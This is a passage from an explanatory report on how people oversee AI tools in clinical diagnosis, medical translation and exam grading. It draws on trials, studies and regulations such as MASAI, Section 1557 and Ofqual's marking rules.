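The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used AI systems much weaker than today's. As AI improves, adding a person should make results worse on more tasks. But an average across experiments doesn't show that every way of combining people and AI fails. In the breast-screening study of learned deferral described earlier, a system that chose between the AI's reading and the clinicians' did better than the usual procedure. Most doctors who use AI have no such system and decide for themselves when to follow the AI's advice, which is the hardest part of the job.

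The authors also cite chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and for some years afterwards people working with computers could beat computers alone. The authors say that by 2017 AI had overtaken even the best mixed teams. Medicine could follow, but a chess player and a program have the same information about the board, whereas a doctor can press on a patient's abdomen or notice that a husband answers every question for his wife. The doctor's contribution depends on how much information she has that the tool lacks, which will vary between an emergency room and an online clinic for sore throats.

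### Trials in breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI helps doctors comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In both, researchers have run randomised trials of software that marks suspicious findings in images.

The largest screening trial, MASAI, assigned 105,915 women in Sweden to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the AI-supported group, the software's risk score determined whether one radiologist read a scan (low or intermediate risk) or two did (high risk). The radiologists also had the software's findings to help them.

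Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%, with no significant increase in false positives.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The trial's final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Many of these are cancers that the screening missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show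 only that AI support was no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with AI support, by 6.7 percentage points. Specificity, the share of healthy women that screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

This is good evidence for using AI, but it doesn't answer the *JAMA* argument. MASAI shows that radiologists do better with AI than without it. It had no group in which the software read scans alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software's results or made them worse.

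There is less evidence on that question. ScreenTrustCAD, another screening trial, compared several ways of reading the same women's scans. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). The radiologist may have improved detection, but the intervals overlap, and a full comparison would also have to count the healthy women called back for tests under each method.

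In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, writes that better scores on a process, such as ordering the recommended test, don't always make patients healthier, a lesson hospitals have spent decades learning. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where a language model helped clinicians record better diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed. His warning weakens the case for autonomous AI, because most of the evidence for it concerns processes. It weakens the case for supervised AI equally, because the Kenyan clinicians had the final say and their patients did no better. His objection supports a trial that compares patients' outcomes under a doctor alone, AI alone and both together.

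### Who gathers the facts

Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, accepts much of the *JAMA* argument. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and management when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors may get in its way. But he has doubts about the curating, because patients arrive with a jumble of complaints and usually don't know which ones matter.

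Wachter pointed to a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), an essay that Wachter published, that the laypeople were describing somebody else's illness. In their example, a case included the worst headache of the patient's life, a classic sign of bleeding in the brain, but the participant told the AI only about a bad headache. They argue that a real sufferer would have said how bad it was.

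That criticism is fair, because it is hard to forget one's own pain. But real patients also leave things out, because they are embarrassed or see no connection between, say, a new pill and a cough. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's main counterexample has a similar flaw, because Google's AMIE system earned its high ratings by interviewing actors, who had learned a case and could answer consistently. AMIE's results do show that software can ask good follow-up questions, which will draw out more information than patients volunteer.

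Zeltzer and colleagues' study is better evidence because the patients were real, and it partly supports each side. The chat collected enough information for the AI to outscore the physicians overall. But the physicians tended to do better in visits where patients told them things they hadn't told the chat, or contradicted their earlier answers about shortness of breath.

Some relevant facts may never reach a chat. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, a physician named Schwamm describes learning to read subtle signs that almost nobody writes down. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), Jolene Ackerson, a consultant who worked as a physician assistant in intensive care, says that more than once, scans and scores indicated that a patient was unchanged, but something felt wrong to her. She acted on the feeling and believes the outcome would otherwise have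 been different.

Stories about a clinician's instinct saving a patient leave out the times she ordered a scan that found nothing, which she has less reason to remember. Without counting both, nobody can tell whether her instinct beats the data. Even if it does, she could have helped the patients in these stories with just the right to order another test or ask for a second look. That more limited power is less risky than the final say on the diagnosis, because an unnecessary scan usually does less harm than abandoning a correct diagnosis.

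Wachter's doubt therefore supports keeping a doctor in the conversation with the patient and giving her the final say on the diagnosis when she has information the tool lacks. It doesn't support letting her overrule the tool when both have the same information. He also expects AI to learn eventually to assemble an accurate picture of a messy case, and his objection would then no longer apply to diagnosis.

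His more lasting objection concerns everything else doctors do. He compares them to a hotel doorman, who seems only to open the door, so the hotel learns what else he did only after replacing him with an automatic one. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. That number is alarming, but it needs to be compared with AI's error rate on the same patients. The analogy also still holds if doctors can do their other work without controlling the diagnosis. A doctor can comfort a frightened patient or explain a result, whoever produced it.

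The two sides agree more on policy than in their predictions. Wachter and Emanuel have joined Alon Bergman in calling for autonomous clinical AI to be licensed in a similar way to doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*.

### Choosing a treatment and answering for it

Andrew Parsons, of the University of Virginia, and Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But in a 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, they argue that deciding what to do next is a different kind of problem. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) sets out their reasoning. Trials and guidelines describe the people researchers studied, but many patients have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. A good treatment for such a patient may depart from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer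 for that deviation".

A correct diagnosis may not settle the treatment, because patients can weigh the same risks differently. In an invented example, two patients have the same irregular heartbeat. For each, a blood-thinning drug would cut the yearly chance of a stroke from 5% to 2% but raise the chance of a serious bleed from 1% to 3%. One patient thinks a stroke would be twice as bad as a bleed. For him, the lower stroke risk counts for 3 × 2, or 6, and the added bleeding risk for 2, so he should take the drug. The other nearly died of a bleed last year and considers another one twice as bad as a stroke. For her, the lower stroke risk counts for 3 and the added bleeding risk for 2 × 2, or 4, so she should refuse it.

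However, the weights in this example come from the patients. If treatment depends on which risks a person is willing to accept, that is a reason to give the final say to the patient before the doctor. A doctor can help patients work out what they want and check that they have understood the numbers. Software might do some of that too, so Parsons and Rodman need a further reason why a doctor must be involved.

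They find it in accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision. They argue that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. A clinician who expects to see the patient again also considers what will preserve their relationship if things go badly.

The argument that accountability improves doctors' decisions needs more evidence. Fear of blame can make a doctor careful, but it can also make her order tests that protect her more than the patient. The physicians in Zeltzer and colleagues' study were accountable for their decisions, yet the scorers rated those decisions below the AI's recommendations. The ratings covered tests, prescriptions and referrals as well as diagnoses, so the AI's lead extends beyond diagnosis, the part of medicine that Parsons and Rodman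 are willing to give up to AI. However, the scorers couldn't measure whether a patient trusted the physician enough to follow the plan.

Accountability also has value apart from accuracy. A patient harmed by a treatment may want somebody to explain why it seemed right, admit a mistake and deal with the consequences. A doctor can do this honestly only if she made the decision or at least understood it. Parsons and Rodman likewise count ownership as real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome, so their argument doesn't support a doctor who signs whatever appears on the screen. Michelle Mello, a Stanford legal scholar, has questioned whether it is fair to put a doctor in that position and sue her when a tool she has learned to trust goes wrong, as Wachter recounts in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026).

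The argument also doesn't cover every treatment decision. In the insulin trial, everyone presumably wanted the patient's blood sugar under control, and the remaining task was to find the right dose. A doctor and patient could choose the target and safe limits, and take responsibility for them, while software adjusted the dose within those limits. This is bounded delegation, level A3 on the autonomy scale described earlier. The case for the doctor's personal judgement is much stronger when the choice is between, say, another round of chemotherapy and a few good months at home.

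The American Medical Association (AMA) takes the broader position that physicians must stay in the loop. Its chief executive, John Whyte, interviewed for Owens's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), doubted that people who go to an emergency room with chest pain want a language model to treat them. Many people would object, and a health service should take that into account. But they might change their minds if the choice were between software now and a doctor in six hours, or if they learned that the software missed fewer heart attacks. The AMA also has an interest in the answer because it represents the people whose work is at stake, as do the Khoslas, who have invested in the alternative.

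Its detailed position is more modest than the slogan. In a framework published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, it lists clinical judgement, human connection and responsible use of technology among physicians' lasting duties, and accepts that individual tasks will change. Whyte said he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" counts as practising medicine. If that is right, a hospital could let software settle some diagnoses without replacing doctors. The framework's better argument is that physicians have to balance competing risks in light of each patient's circumstances and goals. Parsons and Rodman make a similar point about treatment.

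Leaving diagnosis to the tool and treatment to the doctor would be hard in practice. Another test to confirm a diagnosis can mean added cost, delay and sometimes injury for the patient, so the patient's preferences matter in diagnosis as well as treatment. A diagnosis can also look doubtful only after the treatment has failed. A doctor who is responsible for treatment therefore needs the power to reopen the diagnosis when the patient doesn't respond as expected, even if she no longer approves each diagnosis at the start.

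## Translation: when the user cannot read both languages

A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis can look at the scan again, but if she can't read Somali, she can't check a Somali translation by rereading it. She has formal authority over what the hospital tells her patient, but she can override the tool only by withholding the translation, which leaves him with nothing he can read. He can't compare the two texts either, because he reads Somali but not English. A judge who reads an asylum seeker's testimony in translation has the same problem.

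### One sentence in a supervised workflow

Suppose a doctor writes "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine" and translation software drops the "not". The patient reads, in his own language, "Take ibuprofen with this medicine." The sentence is fluent, so he has no reason to question it.

A hospital that supervises its translations might put the sentence through six steps, and the error could survive each of them.

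1. **Machine draft.** The software translates the instructions in seconds and loses the "not".
2. **Quality score.** A second program rates the draft. It may rate this sentence highly, because every other word is right.
3. **Routing.** A rule sends low-scoring sentences to a translator and lets the others through, so she may never see this one.
4. **Post-editing.** The translator corrects the draft. If she reads it only for style, she will find nothing wrong. She has to compare it with the English.
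5. **Sign-off.** The doctor approves the document, but she can vouch only for the English.
6. **Delivery.** The patient takes the instructions home with no means of checking them.

Only post-editing shows the sentence to someone who reads both languages. The translator therefore decides the wording in practice, whoever signs the document. Two signatures would be clearer, with the doctor answering for the advice and the translator for whether the translation matches it.

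Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, reviews the research and finds the strongest evidence for post-editing, in which a professional corrects a machine draft. In a 2025 study by Brewster and colleagues, post-editing was much faster than professional translation alone, and the translations were as good or better. But even a professional is open to automation bias when she has too many drafts to check, and a draft with serious errors in most paragraphs saves her little or no time over translating from the English herself.

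### Quality scores and back-translation

The program in the second step performs quality estimation, predicting how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. Developers train such programs on translations that people have rated or corrected. The score reflects general quality, so a clumsy phrase may lower it about as much as a reversed instruction.

Back-translation needs no special program. The doctor has the software translate its output back into English, then compares the result with what she wrote. In the ibuprofen example, she would probably see that the "not" was missing. But back-translation can also hide an error by correcting it. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, give an example in which an instruction to check the position of a child's feeding tube became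 an instruction to check the "test tube". English uses "tube" for both, so software translating the wrong word back could easily produce "make sure the tube is in the right place". The doctor would see her own sentence and approve the translation. Back-translation can also introduce a new error, which makes a good translation look bad.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, compared quality labels with back-translation. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. They decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and said how confident they were. They did this first without help, then again with one of these aids. Three bilingual physicians had already judged which translations were adequate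 and how much harm each could do.

The quality labels improved the physicians' overall decisions, raising their average score from 11.2 to 19.6 on a scale from −100 to 100 that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones. Back-translation made almost no difference overall (7.9 to 8.6), but it was much better than the labels at exposing dangerous errors. For example, 94% of physicians with a back-translation rightly withheld a mistranslated instruction for taking two antibiotics, compared with 53% of those with a quality label. The physicians with labels did better on the translations that were safe to hand over.

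Neither method helped much with an instruction to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin. Only 31% of the physicians with a back-translation and 23% of those with a label made the right decision about it.

The labels also show what could happen if a hospital used the scores to decide which translations a translator reviews. Nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate to life-threatening risk. The program gave its worst label to four translations, including two of those nine. If a translator had reviewed only those four, seven dangerous translations would have reached patients. If she had reviewed everything below the top label, she would have read half of the sentences and still missed two of the nine. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose many error-prone sentences, so ordinary instructions would contain fewer errors, but reviewing by score could miss a similar share of them.

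Both programs are now old, and newer quality scores may be better. The physicians said they wanted to know where an error was and what kind of medical error it was. A language model could provide this by reporting, for instance, that the translation recommends ibuprofen where the English forbids it. A doctor can act on that more easily than on a score, though she still can't check whether it is right.

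### Error rates by language

Martos and colleagues tested AI translation on 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. They divided these into 148 sections, and professional translators scored an AI translation and a professional translation of each without knowing which was which. The scorers counted an error as clinically impactful if they expected it to delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

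| Language | Sections with such an error, AI | Sections, professional | Whole instructions with such an error, AI | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The difference for Spanish was not statistically significant on either measure. The figures for whole sets of instructions matter more to families, because they have to follow the whole set and one bad section may be enough to cause harm. More than half of the professional Chinese translations also contained at least one impactful error.

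A family might notice some of these errors, such as a translated warning that surgery could cause "changes in poetry" instead of changes in sensation. Omissions are harder to spot. In another translation, the section on what to do when a child felt unwell kept "I do not feel good" but left out the instruction to take the rescue medicine.

The hospital had chosen Microsoft's neural translator, a program built only for translation, over a large language model, partly because its informatics leaders feared that a language model would invent things. Its translations may have been less accurate as a result. Briva-Iglesias describes a 2025 study by Ray and colleagues in which GPT-4o's Spanish translations of instructions for children's care were comparable to professional ones. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, reports a 2025 test by Kong and colleagues in which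 both ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 got about 89% right and Google about 80%.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on translating four short sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot each produced potentially harmful versions of two sets in Albanian and one in Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 produced none, which is encouraging but weak evidence because it made only 12 translations. A tool that made a harmful error in one translation out of five would still have about a 7% chance of making none in 12.

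None of the tools was rated harmful in Vietnamese here, but the Seattle tool had impactful errors in 41% of its Vietnamese sections. The texts, tools and scoring all differed, so a hospital can't assume that an error rate from another hospital's study applies to its own translations. Wu and colleagues used the versions available in September 2024, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. The gap between languages may last longer, because developers have much less Somali text than Spanish text to train on.

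A translation can also be accurate but offensive. HKU Common Core's *Beyond Human vs Machine* summarises a 2025 study in which students in Hong Kong and Australia used chatbots to translate health information for speakers of minority languages. Some of the translations were technically correct but used derogatory terms for disabled children. A parent insulted by the first line might stop reading. Quality scores and back-translations are unlikely to catch this problem.

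### Live interpreting, courts and asylum files

Written instructions can be held until a translator has checked them, but in a live conversation the software speaks as soon as it has a translation, so nobody can review it first. Hlavac (2025), in *AUSIT Position Statement on the use of machine translation*, explains that most machine interpreting links three programs. The first turns speech into text, the second translates the text, and the third reads the translation aloud. Each can pass its errors to the next. If each handled 95% of sentences correctly and their errors were independent, about 86% of sentences would be free of errors after all three steps. Some newer systems don't use this chain.

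There is much less evidence about interpreting than about written translation. Briva-Iglesias finds the research on direct speech translation in health care sparse and hard to draw conclusions from, and reports that professional interpreters still do better than most digital tools in complex cases. A doctor using such a tool can ask the patient to explain the instructions in their own words, which would reveal many misunderstandings. But the tool also translates the answer, so a strange reply could mean that the patient misunderstood or that the tool mistranslated the answer.

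Machine interpreting poses a further problem in court, where judges often have to decide whether a witness is telling the truth. In GC News' *Lost in translation*, Sandra Hale, who studies legal interpreting at UNSW in Sydney, says interpreters convey how something was said as well as what was said. According to Hlavac, machine interpreting loses tone and emphasis and works poorly with dialect and with fast or unclear speech. An asylum seeker describing an attack may speak quickly, unclearly and in dialect.

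If the software gets a date wrong, the applicant may seem to contradict an earlier interview. The judge could take this as a sign of lying, and the applicant wouldn't know which word had been mistranslated. Error rates from hospital leaflets are a poor guide to this risk. A court can reduce the risk by keeping the recording or the original document, so that a second interpreter can check a disputed passage before the judge relies on it.

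### The American rule on human review

American law doesn't leave the choice of reviewer to the hospital. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes, and its regulations cover nearly every organisation in the health system, as Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, explain. The government's online code, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, sets out three situations in which a machine translation "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator":

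- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Any one of these is enough, and instructions for taking medicine will usually meet at least one. The rule has no exception for a high quality score, so a hospital can't lawfully let its routing step send such instructions out unread. The translator must be proficient in both languages and able to translate accurately and impartially, which rules out a doctor who only studied Spanish at school. But the clause doesn't specify how the translator should review the text or how much time to allow, so a hospital could satisfy its wording with a hurried check that catches very few errors.

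Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote the rule, justified it by saying that all the studies it had reviewed found error rates too high for use in health care. That was a fair description of older tools, but the newer results for Spanish make it hard to defend as a claim about every language.

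The review requirement was still in the code on 20 July 2026. A court struck out parts of the same regulations in October 2025, but only those that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. An HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

Enforcement is less certain. Youdelman and de Kervor explain that HHS's Office for Civil Rights can investigate, and that in some circumstances the people affected can sue. On 23 July 2026, HHS stopped treating unintended discriminatory effects as violations of Title VI, the older civil-rights law that protects people with limited English. It will now pursue intentional discrimination, though it may use statistical disparities as evidence. The announcement doesn't mention Section 1557 or translation, but Section 1557's enforcement mechanisms come partly from Title VI, according to CustomsMobile's *Enforcement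 mechanisms*, which reproduces the regulation. A hospital that skips review to save money still breaks a specific requirement, even if it doesn't intend to discriminate, but it is unclear how actively the office will pursue such cases.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights has often negotiated reforms. Its *Enforcement Success Stories Involving Persons with Limited English Proficiency* include a 2014 agreement with a rural Californian hospital to improve its language services. In September 2026, the office reached an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over a deaf patient's emergency care (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2026). That patient would have known that communication had failed, but someone who receives a fluent, incorrect translation may not realise it is wrong, and so has no reason to complain. Regulators would find more of these errors by having translators check a random sample of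 the translations hospitals send out.

### What translators' organisations ask for

AUSIT, the professional association for Australian translators and interpreters, puts more weight on disclosure. Its statement, which Hlavac prepared, says providers must tell clients when they use AI, so that clients can choose a human instead. Before translators and revisers decide whether to take a job, providers should also tell them if AI wrote the draft. A reviser who knows this can look for the errors machines tend to make, such as a missing sentence in otherwise fluent text.

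The statement builds on one issued in March 2025 by NAATI, the body that certifies Australian translators and interpreters. NAATI's statement covers the benefits of AI, the risks of using it unsupervised and the role of the human practitioner. AUSIT holds human translators accountable for their work and liable for errors. It wants providers to explain who is accountable when a tool does the work, and reports that most Australian government agencies consider the risk unacceptable when accountability is unclear.

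AUSIT's members have an interest in keeping this work, as doctors do in keeping diagnosis. Their case for human review is still strong where error rates are high, but it is weaker for simple Spanish instructions, where the best tools may already do as well as a professional. The right to choose a human translator is also of little use to a patient if the hospital has none available.

### When the alternative is no translation

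Professional translation is often too slow for a patient going home that day. Martos and colleagues report that it commonly takes several days, or 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. A rule requiring human review did not get the other 92% a reviewed translation. *Beyond translation* adds that interpreters are often scarce, delayed or expensive, and cites evidence that any language assistance leads to better understanding than improvised efforts.

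The fair comparison is therefore sometimes between an unreviewed translation and none. Let *q* be the chance that the machine's version is safe, *N* the average harm from giving the patient no translation, and *W* the average harm from giving him a wrong one. If a safe translation prevents the harm, the machine's version is the better choice when

(1 − *q*)*W* < *N*, or *q* > 1 − *N*/*W*.

If a wrong translation is no worse than none, any chance of a safe one is worth taking. If it does five times as much harm as no translation, *q*, the probability that the translation is safe, has to exceed 80%. In the Seattle study, 93% of the Spanish sections were free of impactful errors, compared with 59% of the Vietnamese, 48% of the Chinese and 8% of the Somali, so only Spanish would meet that threshold. If a wrong translation does twice as much harm, the threshold falls to 50% and Vietnamese meets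 it too. The access argument is therefore weaker for languages in which translators are harder to find, even though patients who speak them most need the help.

*N* and *W* also depend on the message. A patient who can't read the date of his next appointment may miss it, and a wrong date does little more harm than no date. A wrong dose could do much more harm than no written dose, especially if a pharmacist would otherwise have explained the dose through an interpreter. *Beyond translation* notes that patients often find even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring. This reassurance is a benefit if the message is right, but it could stop a patient from questioning a wrong one.

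Many researchers who see promise in these tools don't ask for unsupervised use. Wu and colleagues think AI translation could help where other services are limited, but want humans to supervise it. Martos and colleagues expect review to take less time as the tools improve, and want the tools further developed and validated before hospitals use them in languages other than Spanish.

The American rule makes some allowance for emergencies. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, says an ambulance worker with no other language help may use machine translation while somebody finds an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. When a text doesn't need review, the office says patients should be warned that the translation may contain errors.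 The later check protects the patient only if the hospital keeps a copy of the translation and can reach the patient when the translator finds a mistake. A warning helps less, because the patient can't tell which sentences are wrong, but it could include a phone number for an interpreter.

Hospitals can also do much of the translation in advance. Of the 34 sets of instructions in the Seattle sample, 27 consisted entirely of standard templates. A professional could translate each template once, and a second could check it. Only the text written for a particular patient, such as a changed dose, would then need translating on the day, and a translator could review a few sentences much sooner than a whole document.

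## Teaching: grades, feedback and tutoring

A student can read every comment an AI tool makes on her essay, so she can check its work more easily than a patient who can't compare a translation with the original. But she is still learning the subject and often can't tell whether the comments are right. How much this matters depends on what the tool is used for. A final grade can keep her out of a university course whether or not she accepts it, while comments on a draft have no effect unless she acts on them. Tutoring software has no formal authority over her either, but it affects what she learns by influencing what she practises and how much of the thinking she does herself.

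### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

The usual safeguard for AI grading is teacher review. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The proposed grade was always wrong. It was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one correct answer and deserved 2. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the other half that an AI system had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

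The researchers called the difference between that grade and the correct one the "grading fairness gap". A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

| Proposed grade | Average gap, colleague named | Average gap, AI named | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

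When the grade was too harsh, naming the AI widened the gap by 22%, based on the statistically adjusted difference of 0.30 points. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, naming the AI made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

Teachers also did poorly when they thought they were correcting a colleague. Even with the right and wrong answers marked, their grades were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, which left about half of the original three-point error. Some may have thought that a few answers deserved more weight, or that a grade of 2 out of 10 was too discouraging.

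The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated themselves highly on technology. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, science teachers, teachers without a postgraduate degree and those who rated themselves lower on technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap. Still, the results give schools no reason to assume that the teachers most eager to use AI will be the best at checking its work.

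The reason the label mattered is less clear. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. But the teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient cases, which doesn't fit that explanation well. They gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. On average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, so general scepticism about AI evidently doesn't guarantee that a teacher will correct it.

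A labelling experiment can isolate the effect of a name because everything else stays the same, but it can't show how often real grading tools make mistakes. Nor can this one show whether teachers who use such tools grade more fairly than teachers working alone, because every teacher was given a proposed mark. Each teacher also saw only one exercise, so they couldn't learn whether the grader was reliable, and their answers didn't affect any real student. In a real classroom, the correct grade would be harder to work out and the teacher might have 30 more essays to mark, which could make her defer more to the proposed mark or rely more on her own view.

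### How Texas supervises automated scoring

Some exam authorities don't have a person review every mark. Texas, for example, uses software to score most written answers in its state school tests (STAAR). The Texas Education Agency describes the procedure in *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

1. Educators choose sample answers that illustrate each score, and trained people score answers from a trial of the question.
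2. The agency trains the software on those scores, then tests it on answers it has not processed. It must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and produce a similar spread of scores.
3. In the real test, the software scores every answer written in English. People also score at least a quarter of them, which lets the agency monitor the software.
4. Answers on which the software has low confidence, often because they fall between two scores, go to a person. So do unusual ones, such as those with unfamiliar vocabulary.
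5. A school district can pay for a person to rescore an answer. The agency waives the fee if the score changes.

Whenever a person scores an answer, that score counts. People score every answer written in Spanish. For the roughly three quarters of answers that no person reads, the software's score is final, within limits that people set. This is level A3 on the autonomy scale described earlier.

The low-confidence rule doesn't catch the software's confident mistakes, so Texas also depends on its sample. Even a large sample can fail to reveal a problem. In 2025, a technical fault in Massachusetts led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). People were scoring 10% of the essays as a check, but the state learned of the fault after a teacher in Lowell noticed that her students' scores looked wrong.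 A district official rescored one essay from 0 to 6 out of 7. A random tenth would have contained about 140 of the faulty scores among 75,000 essays, or fewer than one in 500, which would hardly change an average agreement rate. Checkers therefore also need to investigate individual scores that are very different from a person's.

Texas school districts have challenged the software's scores. The Austin Chronicle reported in 2026 that Dallas had submitted more than 5,000 tests for rescoring and that people raised the scores of about a third. Districts choose which tests to send and have reason to pick those most likely to gain, so this doesn't show that a third of all the software's scores are too low. A second person would also have changed some scores if people had graded the tests first. A fairer comparison would have people rescore a random mix of answers without knowing whether software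 or a person had scored them first.

In the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard, rejects the idea that Texas is casually putting essays into ChatGPT. He is right that the agency trains and checks its scoring software for each question. Ho also advises the state's testing programme and testified for the state in a legal dispute over the test. Texas has a financial reason to keep the software, because it hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than the year before and saved about $9.8 million.

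### Why agreement doesn't make a grade fair

Developers usually defend a scoring tool by showing that it agrees with human markers. The simplest measure is the percentage of essays on which they agree, but this can look high when nearly everyone gets the same result. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a tool each pass 90% of essays, and they agree on 88%. By chance alone they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.33. Of every ten essays that the person fails, the tool fails just four. For grades with many levels, testers often use a weighted version in which a disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

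*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.951 between AI scores and the average human scores for 117 written responses. Correlation measures whether the tool and the person put essays in a similar order, so a tool that took two marks off every essay could still have a perfect correlation. But the paper also plots the scores and finds that most AI scores were close to the human averages.

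A tool's marks can agree closely with fair marks overall and still be unfair to a minority of students. Suppose a tenth of a class writes in a second language, and the tool takes one mark off each of their essays and adds about 0.11 to everyone else's. The class average is unchanged. If marks typically differ from the average by about two points, and the two groups are equally able on average, the correlation with fair marks is still about 0.99. An exam board would find the problem only by checking each group's marks separately.

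A tool that closely matches human markers also reproduces their faults. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, Williamson (2026) explains that agreement alone is evidence only that a tool predicts human marks, not that it rewards the qualities the exam is supposed to measure. A tool might reward long words because good students tend to use them. Its marks would then agree with examiners' marks until students learned to add long words to weak essays. Williamson cites tests in which some language-model scorers gave undeserved marks to essays with shuffled words and to nonsense written in complex language.

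A tool's disagreements with other markers can also be more damaging than a person's. A harsh examiner affects only the scripts she marks, and other examiners may be more generous, but a tool's bias affects every student whose writing style it undervalues.

AI and human markers may agree least on the essays where the grade matters most. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading AI systems on more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The AI matched the degree class that human markers had awarded only about half the time, and often misjudged the best and worst essays. Because most essays are middling, a tool that gives nearly all of them middling marks can still look accurate on average. We would need to know how often two human markers agree on the class before counting every mismatch as an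 AI error. The systems dated from April, and newer ones may do better.

### What England allows

English rules would not permit the Texan system for national qualifications, because Ofqual's regulations require human judgement and so AI can't be the only marker. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* traces the rule to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person". Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) concludes that AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual sees more promise in using AI to train examiners and check the quality of their marking.

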